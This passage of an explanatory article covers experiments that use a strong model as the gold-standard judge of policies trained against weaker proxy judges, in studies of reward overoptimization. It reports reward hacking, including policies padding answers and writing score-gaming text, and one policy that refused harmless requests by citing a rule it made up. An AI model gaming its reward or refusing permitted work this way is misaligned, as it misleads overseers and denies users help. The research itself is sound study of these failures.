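# Using a stronger model as the gold-standard judge of policies trained against weaker judges

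## What is a gold-standard judge, and why let a model stand in for human raters?

A gold-standard judge is a language model whose verdicts researchers treat as the truth in experiments on training other language models with feedback. This training needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and nobody can write a formula for that for most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice, summaries or stories. Developers collect opinions on the answers instead. Human opinions are expensive and slow to collect, so researchers who study how this training goes wrong often have a capable model supply them.

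### Training on preferences

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. They began with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They showed hired labellers a post with two summaries, asked which was better, and collected 64,832 such comparisons. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. It takes a post and a summary as input and outputs a single number. Finally, they scored the summarizer's output with the reward model and adjusted the summarizer to make high-scoring text more likely.

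The policy is the model being trained. A judge is anything that scores or compares the policy's answers, such as a reward model that outputs a number or an ordinary chatbot prompted to give a verdict.

The Bradley–Terry model turns people's choices between answers into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a typical example of such a choice. Asked who the president of South Africa was,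 one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this might have changed. The human rater preferred the second answer.

Pairwise judging means choosing the better of two answers. Pointwise judging means scoring one answer alone, such as giving an essay a 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. People often find comparisons easier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues reported this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for some of their tasks, which involved short video clips of game-playing programs and simulated robots.

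There are two common ways to use a judge. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the user sees the one the judge scores highest. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to change the policy. If the judge scores a summary that names the main problem above one that leaves it out, the update makes summaries like the first more probable, and thousands of such updates change the model substantially.

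KL distance, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy has moved from the original. It is the average difference, in nats, between an answer's log-probability under the trained policy and under the original, taken over many answers written by the trained policy. A policy that dropped half of its old answers (by probability) and kept the rest in their old proportions would have moved ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and about 3.2 for best-of-64. It grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, according to OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Reinforcement learning can reach the same distance without drawing that many samples for each prompt.

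Developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to limit how far the policy moves during training. Stiennon and colleagues explained that this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its output close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on.

The second reason also shows the problem with the whole procedure. A judge imitates human raters imperfectly, and training pushes the policy toward any text that scores well, including text the judge overrates. At first, the answers improve as the score rises. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the judge's training data. The judge learns to reward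 length, the policy learns to write longer answers, and soon the answers are longer than any the judge saw in training and the extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does improve at what the judge measures, even on new prompts, but the measure is flawed. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

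### Why human labels run out

To find where a policy's true quality peaks, a researcher has to measure that quality at many points during training. The judge used in training can't do this, because its score keeps rising after the true quality starts to fall. Human raters could, but Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that although researchers had often noticed the effect, the expense had kept anyone from measuring it carefully. Estimating how often people prefer one policy to another takes many labels because the differences are small, and fitting a curve takes many such estimates.

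When two policies are about equally good, 2,500 comparisons estimate the win rate with a standard error of one percentage point. A study that trains one policy against each of ten judges and measures each policy at twenty stages has 200 win rates to estimate, so it needs roughly half a million comparisons. That is nearly eight times the number Stiennon and colleagues collected for their entire project. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at roughly a dollar, sometimes above ten, and the price of a label from a frontier model at under a cent. Labels for this modest study would therefore cost at least $500,000 from humans and less than $5,000 from a model, and repeating it with a different KL penalty would cost the same again.

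### A model in the raters' place

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on human comparisons because they judged that direct human scoring would be far too expensive for systems that practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. As a check, they ran the same training with a "synthetic oracle" in place of the person. Given two clips, it picked whichever had earned more reward in the underlying task. This works because Atari games keep score, but a request for advice about a first date has no score to look up.

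Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained earlier on human preferences, as their gold-standard judge and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. Because the large model needed only compute to score any answer at any stage, they could track quality as it rose, peaked and then fell, closely enough to fit formulas to the curves.

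The case for this design is an analogy with chatbot training, where a large reward model imitates human judgement, which is more complicated still. In the simulation, a small model imitates a large one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws this parallel explicitly. The gold model is usually much bigger than the models trained to imitate it because, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the difference in size mimics the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

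The analogy between a gold model and human raters is weak in at least two ways. First, the gold model of Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, whereas human annotators typically agree with one another on 60 to 75% of comparisons. Coste and colleagues added noise by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, but random flips probably don't resemble real disagreement well, because it tends to cluster on hard cases. Second, language models resemble each other more than they resemble people, and Gao and colleagues warned that results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. If the gold model shares a small model's mistakes, a policy can exploit those mistakes without lowering its gold score, and the problem will look milder in the simulation than it would in a real setting.

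Recent studies keep this design but use different models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold-standard judge. It avoids Qwen3 for this role because the judges being trained are Qwen3 models, and sharing a model family could introduce bias. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) instead takes its policies, weak judges and gold-standard judge all from the Qwen3 family, which allows a consistent comparison across model sizes. The weaker judges in such studies are called proxy judges because they stand in for the gold-standard judge during training.

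Each of these experiments has three roles: labeling the data that the proxy judge learns from, rewarding the policy while it trains, and scoring the policy afterwards.

| | Labels the data | Rewards the policy | Scores the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired labellers | Reward model | Hired labellers |
| Gao and colleagues | 6B gold reward model | Reward models, 3M to 3B | The same 6B model |
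| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Fine-tuned Qwen3 judges, 1.7B to 14B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B Qwen3 judge, itself trained on Reddit votes | Qwen3 judges, mostly trained on its labels, 0.6B to 14B | The same 32B judge |

In every row, the labeller and the scorer are deliberately the same judge. Any gap between the proxy score (the average rating from the proxy judge) and the gold score (the average from the gold-standard judge) therefore comes from the proxy's failure to copy the gold-standard judge, rather than from a difference between two standards. The drawback is that if the gold-standard judge makes an error in the labels, the scoring doesn't penalize it.

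### Three meanings of "gold"

The word "gold" covers three different things in this literature, and papers slide between them.

A judge can be the gold standard by stipulation. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, a good answer is defined as one that the 6B model scores highly, so the model's scores cannot be wrong. This definition is enough for some questions. For example, we can study whether a policy trained against a small copy of a rater eventually gets low scores from the original, even if the original has odd standards.

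It can also mean the best available estimate of quality. A judge in this sense can be mistaken, so it makes sense to ask how often. Raychev and colleagues are careful to call theirs a "learned anchor", and it matches the vote-based ranking of held-out story pairs 79% of the time. Human labels are a gold standard in this sense too. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier project in which labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

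The gold standard can also mean the true quality of an answer, including whether it was accurate, useful and what the person wanted. No experiment observes this directly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people intend. As an example of that gap, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

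When gold scores are stipulated to be the measure of quality, a claim can be true by that measure and still be false about actual quality. Suppose judge A trains policies with much higher gold scores than judge B does, because A's policies write longer answers and the gold-standard judge scores longer answers higher. That preference could easily come from people. In the summarization project, length differences accounted for about a third of the advantage that the larger policy trained on feedback had over its purely supervised counterpart, so a model trained on such labels may well learn to favor length. "A trains better policies" would then be correct within the simulation but wrong for a reader who wanted three sentences and got twelve. Cruder failures also happen. One policy trained by Liu and colleagues earned high gold scores by refusing harmless requests and citing a rule it had made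 up.

### Benchmarks, AI feedback and checkable tasks

Models often grade other models, but usually not as gold-standard judges in this sense. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, for example, a strong model such as GPT-4.1 compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline to estimate how good the policy is. The strong model only does the scoring, and the policy need not have been trained against a copy of it. In the experiments described here, by contrast, researchers score policies mainly to find out which proxy judge is better to train against.

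Developers also use model-written labels to build real products, a practice called AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while synthetic data has little noise and more bias. In a simulation, the low noise is convenient and the bias is harmless, because the judge's preferences are correct by definition. A product team can't make that assumption, and its labels have to be good because they affect users.

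For some tasks, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, a program can check the answer. Training on these tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs no learned judge. A single prompt can combine both kinds of task. Lambert's example asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but assessing whether the poem is good requires a judge.

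## How is such an experiment built, step by step?

Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of proxy judge as sources of reward. Reasoning judges write out their thinking before giving a score, while non-reasoning judges score immediately. They follow the usual order of labelling answers, training proxy judges on the labels, training policies against those judges, and scoring the policies.

### Labelling the answers

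The answers came from the preference data behind Tulu 3, a family of openly documented chat models. Each entry pairs one prompt with two answers. In some entries the answers come from an early version of a Llama model, and in the rest from a mixed pool of models. Liu and colleagues used only entries from the mixed pool, to help the judges generalize. They took 100,000 of these entries, which left about 164,000 scored answers after filtering.

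The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues told it to prioritize whether the answer did exactly what the user asked, no more and no less, followed by helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. They also told it to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor, because policies in their preliminary runs had started to write such answers. They ran the judge at its highest reasoning setting and at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token, so it should give the same answer the same score each time.

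An open-weight gold-standard judge was useful because the researchers wanted to train the reasoning judges on its visible thinking as well as its scores. A closed model that hides its thinking would have supplied only scores.

### Training the proxy judges

The proxy judges start as Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A non-reasoning judge learns through supervised fine-tuning to predict the score that gpt-oss-120b gave, based on the prompt and the answer. A reasoning judge is first fine-tuned in the same way on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning followed by its score. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

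*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which has the model write several outputs for the same prompt (eight in this study). It subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four outputs earn 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the adjusted rewards are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update then makes the first output more probable and the last one less probable. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second large network to predict rewards and uses its predictions as the baseline instead of the group's mean. Lambert notes that GRPO saves memory by not using that network.

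For a reasoning judge, an output is a stretch of reasoning that ends in a score. Its reward depends on how close that score, ŝ, comes to the gold-standard judge's score, s:

r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

The number 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². A perfect match earns 1, a score off by one earns 0.99, and a score off by three earns 0.89. A score off by nine earns 0, which is still more than the −1 for an output with no valid score.

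This makes a malformed output by far the worst mistake. Suppose seven of eight outputs receive rewards of about 0.98 and the eighth contains no valid score. GRPO adjusts the rewards to about −2.6 for the eighth and about +0.4 for each of the other seven, with almost no difference between the most and least accurate of them. So we should expect this stage to teach format first, and it did. Before this stage, 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the model repeated itself without stopping. Afterwards the rate was below 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of the stage's benefit to this drop.

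### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Before using a proxy judge in training, researchers check how well it copies the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers. For scores from 0 to 9, the share of exact matches is a poor measure, because an 8 in place of a 9 counts as no better than a 0. Liu and colleagues instead used Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples held out from the judges' training.

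In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) defines alpha as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between the raters and D_e is the disagreement expected if scores were matched to answers at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between them. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

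Suppose the gold-standard judge scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a proxy judge scores them 1, 6, 6 and 7. The squared differences are 1, 4, 0 and 1, so D_o, their average, is 1.5. D_e is the average squared difference over every possible pair of the eight pooled scores, which is 12. Alpha is then 1 − 1.5/12, or 0.875, even though the judges gave the same score only once.

The proxy judges reached about that level. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used without reasoning, had an alpha of 0.42 as released and 0.88 after fine-tuning on the labels.

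Alpha doesn't reliably show how good a training signal a judge gives. If the proxy judge in the example had given 1, 3, 5 and 7, one point too low every time, alpha would be 0.92. But GRPO subtracts the group mean, so this judge would train a policy exactly as the gold-standard judge would. It is more worrying that a judge with a high alpha can give a poor signal. Alpha is computed over answers to many prompts. Some of those answers are very good and some are very bad, and a judge can get a high alpha by telling them apart. In training, it has to rank eight answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, which are often much closer in quality.

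### Training the policies

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, the proxy judge scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps.

The policies trained on about 117,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 collection that the judges had not trained on. If the researchers had reused the judges' prompts, each proxy judge would already have seen gold-standard scores for answers to them. It might have memorized which answers scored well, making it more accurate during policy training than it would be on fresh prompts. Overoptimization would then probably set in later than in practice. Larger models tend to memorize more, so this could also distort the comparison between judge sizes. The 1,000 test prompts are separate from both sets, so a policy can't score well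 just because it has trained on them.

Other studies separate their prompts in similar ways. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 prompts for the judges, 10,000 for the policies and 1,000 for evaluation, with no overlap. Raychev and colleagues kept the training prompts apart but used the same 1,000 records to validate the gold-standard judge, the proxy judges and the policies. They acknowledge that these measurements are not independent, since anything odd about those records could affect all three.

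#### Why the reward is an expected score

A judge that scores in whole numbers will often give several of the eight answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a group in which six answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are ties, so GRPO gets no signal about which of the six top answers is best. If all eight rewards are equal, every adjusted reward is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

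Liu and colleagues reduced ties by using the judge's expected score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each digit from 0 to 9. The expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. Suppose the judge assigns one answer a 10% probability of scoring 6, 60% of 7 and 30% of 8, and another answer 5% of 6, 55% of 7 and 40% of 8. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 7.35, so the second answer gets the higher reward.

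There is good evidence that these small differences carry information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on pairs of answers where people had marked the better one. The expected score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. When the models scored answers one at a time on a nine-point scale, the most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B.

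The effect of finer scores on the trained policy is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings made ties less common in all eight settings, but the resulting policies did better in only 10 of 16 comparisons. The benefit was more consistent with the stronger of the two training judges, whose ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons.

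Expected scores also have a drawback with GRPO. Because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, rewards of 6.02, 6, 6 and 5.98 have the same effect as rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4. If a gap of 0.02 is just noise in the judge's probabilities, the policy learns from it as strongly as from a real difference. Expected scores also probably help less with reasoning judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that after a judge writes out its reasoning, its probabilities bunch more tightly around one score, so the expected score is closer to a whole number.

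### Scoring the policies

Gpt-oss-120b both supplied the labels and scores the finished policies, so a low gold score can't come from a difference between the labeling and scoring standards. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b only for the final scoring and trained their policies against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b as released. Their method is a sensible way to find out which setup gives good results by an outside standard, but it doesn't show why a policy does badly.

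Liu and colleagues ran a small version of this too. They trained policies against Qwen3-4B as released, without fine-tuning it to match gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge. The policies' scores from Qwen3-4B rose quickly, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only a little. Qwen3-4B did far better as a reasoning judge after fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b's labels and reasoning, so comparing untuned judges would partly have measured how much each one already resembled gpt-oss-120b.

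The gold-standard judge also comes from a different model family than the proxy judges. Wang and colleagues trained proxy judges from three families on the same data and compared their scores with the gold scores. The proxy judges overrated policies from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than they did other policies. This gap existed before any policy training and didn't grow with further optimization.

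This matters for Liu and colleagues because two of their three policies and all of their proxy judges are Qwen models. If the gold-standard judge were also a Qwen model, any family premium would probably raise the proxy and gold scores together and go unnoticed. With gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge, the premium should appear as a gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues didn't have this protection, since all of their reward models used the GPT-3 architecture.

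Raychev and colleagues, who used Qwen3 models throughout, describe a subtler risk, which is still only a hypothesis. Fine-tuning may change a judge's preferences mainly on text that resembles its training data. On the unusual text that a heavily trained policy writes, the proxy judges and the gold-standard judge might all revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models, and agree for that reason. They suggest testing this by comparing the gold-standard judge with the model it was fine-tuned from, on answers from early and late in the policy's training.

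### Reading the gold and proxy curves

At each checkpoint, the policy answers the N test prompts, and both judges score the same answers. If G(x, y) is the gold-standard judge's score for answer y to prompt x, and P(x, y) is the proxy judge's, then

gold score = (1/N) Σ G(xᵢ, yᵢ)

proxy score = (1/N) Σ P(xᵢ, yᵢ)

If the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the researchers average over those as well. With 1,000 prompts and individual scores that vary with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of each average is about 0.06, so differences of a few tenths of a point between checkpoints are usually real. Differences between separate training runs also reflect randomness in training, which more test prompts can't reduce. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their main runs with three random seeds.

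Here is a made-up example with five checkpoints. The last column shows the capture index, Wang and colleagues' term for the share of the proxy score's gain since the start that the gold score doesn't match.

| Training step | Proxy score | Gold score | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | – |
| 200 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 0.40 |
| 800 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 1.09 |
| 1,200 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.00 |

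In the first 200 steps the proxy score rises by 1.4 and the gold score by 1.1, so most of the gain is real according to the gold-standard judge. Over the next 200 steps the proxy score rises almost as fast, but the gold score gains only 0.4. The gold score is highest at step 400, though the true peak could lie anywhere between steps 200 and 800. After the peak, the policy is overoptimized. At step 800 the capture index is already above 1, which means the policy is worse than it was before training. A developer who could see only the proxy column would choose the final checkpoint, which has the lowest gold score of the five.

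The gold score doesn't always fall like this. In one run by Wang and colleagues, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat until training ended at step 600, while the proxy score kept rising. They credit the KL penalty, but I doubt that's the whole explanation, because when they made the penalty five times weaker, the gold score still fell by only 0.07 standard deviations from its peak. Liu and colleagues normally used no penalty, and when they tried several penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, the gold score collapsed every time. They also trained for twice as many steps, which may account for part of the difference.

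If both curves rise until the end of training, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to produce a kind of answer that both judges overrate. The curves look the same in either case, so someone has to read the answers to tell which happened.

Comparing two proxy judges also requires choosing which point on each curve to use. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy against a fine-tuned reasoning judge and another against the same model without fine-tuning. At step 460, the policy trained against the untuned judge had the higher gold rating, 542 to 501. But the other policy had reached 803 earlier in training and then declined. Fine-tuning the judge therefore helps if a developer can stop at the peak, but slightly hurts if training always runs for 460 steps. The peak of a noisy curve also overstates the policy's quality, since the highest of many measurements is partly luck.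 Raychev and colleagues therefore also report the average of each run's five best checkpoints, and Wang and colleagues smooth the curve before locating the peak.

Finally, the two curves need a common scale before the gap between them can be interpreted. Liu and colleagues get this with almost no extra work, because both judges score from 0 to 9 and one learned from the other. Reward models that output a bare number have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the untrained policy's average 0. Raychev and colleagues use Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn wins and losses into a number. They fit the ratings separately for each judge, so a rating of 900 from both the gold and proxy judges doesn't imply that the judges agree.

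### Variations on the design

The gold-standard judge can be a reward model or a prompted language model. A reward model is fast and rarely produces ties, but it gives no reasoning for a proxy judge to learn from. Wang and colleagues averaged two reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama, so that neither family alone would set the standard. The two agreed on 91% of sampled pairs, and two judges from an unrelated family, Gemma, agreed with the average on 85 to 86%. A prompted model's standard is easier to inspect and change because part of it is written in the prompt, but the text being graded can manipulate the model's verdict.

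Labels can be comparisons instead of scores. Raychev and colleagues had their gold-standard judge choose the better of two stories, and trained the policies with online DPO (direct preference optimization). The policy writes two stories, the proxy judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the rejected one. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers showed the proxy judge each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. Liu and colleagues also tried comparisons, with GRPO, and rewarded each answer by the share of the other seven answers it beat. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with scores.

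Researchers also choose how noisy to make the labels. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, so a pair scored 5.01 and 5.00 got the same label as a pair scored 9 and 1. The proxy models therefore couldn't learn how confident the gold model was, and the researchers had to rescale the proxies' outputs afterwards. They also tried drawing each label at random according to the gold model's confidence, which would make the first pair's label close to a coin flip, but this gave noisier results. Wang and colleagues trained only on pairs that their gold reward clearly separated. This makes learning easier, but it removes the close calls on which human raters disagree most, so the resulting proxy judges are probably better than ones trained on the same number of human labels.

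The last choice is where the gold-standard judge's preferences come from. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. This ties the standard to the preferences of real readers, but only for short stories. The votes were all on stories that people wrote, so they don't show how well the judge predicts readers' opinions of a trained policy's stories. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as released, which let them cover many kinds of request without collecting any human data. Its standard comes from OpenAI's training and a page of instructions, so rewriting the instructions would change the gold standard somewhat.

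## What did the first experiments find?

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect proxy judge before its answers get worse. They found that the policy's score from the gold-standard judge follows a simple curve, whose peak shifts predictably with the size of the proxy judge.

Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, already trained on human-written examples of following instructions. The 6B gold reward model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy judges on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the rest. They then optimized the policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout.

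One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's gold score was higher than the sponge's, which shows how odd the gold model's scores can be, although they define quality in this experiment.

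### Two formulas for the gold score

KL distance behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. If R is the gain in gold score over the untrained policy, their formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. Both depend on the proxy judge and the optimization method.

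The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, where the KL distance is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or about 5.9 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and checked that it extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. It also can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes that, but the result extrapolated substantially worse. Neither formula came from a theory, so both are best read as good descriptions of the data.

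### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls to zero when d is e times that value, where the KL distance is about 7.4 times as large.

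In a made-up example, the coefficient α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β is 0.2 for both.

| KL distance (nats) | d | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | negative | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | 20.1 | negative | 0 |

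In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice a user would see only a mild decline. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, so it can do much more damage.

The real experiments showed the same pattern, with reinforcement learning needing far more KL distance than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the original policy would write. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, and KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL distance without affecting either score.

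KL distance is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

### Larger judges and more data

Larger proxy judges produced better policies. In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers could use one value of α for every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The coefficients that varied with proxy size followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each doubling in size changed them by a similar amount.

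The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small error in estimating β would cause a large error in predicting when to stop. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gain, from 1.48 to 3.01, and moves the peak from 55 nats to 403.

Later studies support the finding about judge size. Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed reward hacking and raised the peak gold score, though every policy trained against one still collapsed by the end. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy against non-reasoning judges of several sizes and averaged each run's five best gold ratings. The average rose from 1467 with a 4B judge to 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy.

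Training proxies on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. A judge that guesses has a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons (lower is better). The proxies' loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones, so they needed new examples rather than more training steps.

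#### A law for the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing law: the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance.

Their theory assumes that the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy within a KL distance of K nats from its starting point can then improve its average gold score by at most σ√(2K). If σ is 1, the gain is at most 2 at a distance of 2 nats and at most 4 at 8 nats. This explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score at first rise with the square root of KL distance.

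The limit from data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The theory treats the scores of all answers as independent, so the comparisons give no information about any others. The best a policy can do is pick the top answer among those compared. The expected maximum of 2M draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, and this bound grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

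Real judges do generalize from one answer to another, so the law needed testing. Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold-standard judge and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a line in M explained only 57%. Statistical tests favoured √log M over log M only for the two larger proxies. The difference hardly matters to a developer, because each further doubling of the data brings a small gain under either law.

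The good fit down to 600 comparisons also casts doubt on the threshold at 2,000. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, but this contradicted some of their internal findings, and they thought it might be an artifact of their setup.

The theory explains the rise in the gold score but not the fall. It assumes that the proxy judge gives each answer its expected gold score given the data, so a policy that raises the proxy score also raises the expected gold score. But real proxies make systematic mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that select or reweight answers from a fixed policy, so nobody yet knows whether the data law holds for reinforcement learning.

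### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared their 1.2B and 6B policies and found no sign that the more capable 6B policy exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when trained against reasoning judges. Their 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, the 4B policy at about step 320, and the 8B policy at about step 130. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, which concerned KL distance instead of training steps. The larger policies might have covered more KL distance per step, although in the experiments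 of Gao and colleagues the 6B policy covered less per step than the 1.2B one. With non-reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues used David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects to explain why the proxy and gold scores diverge.

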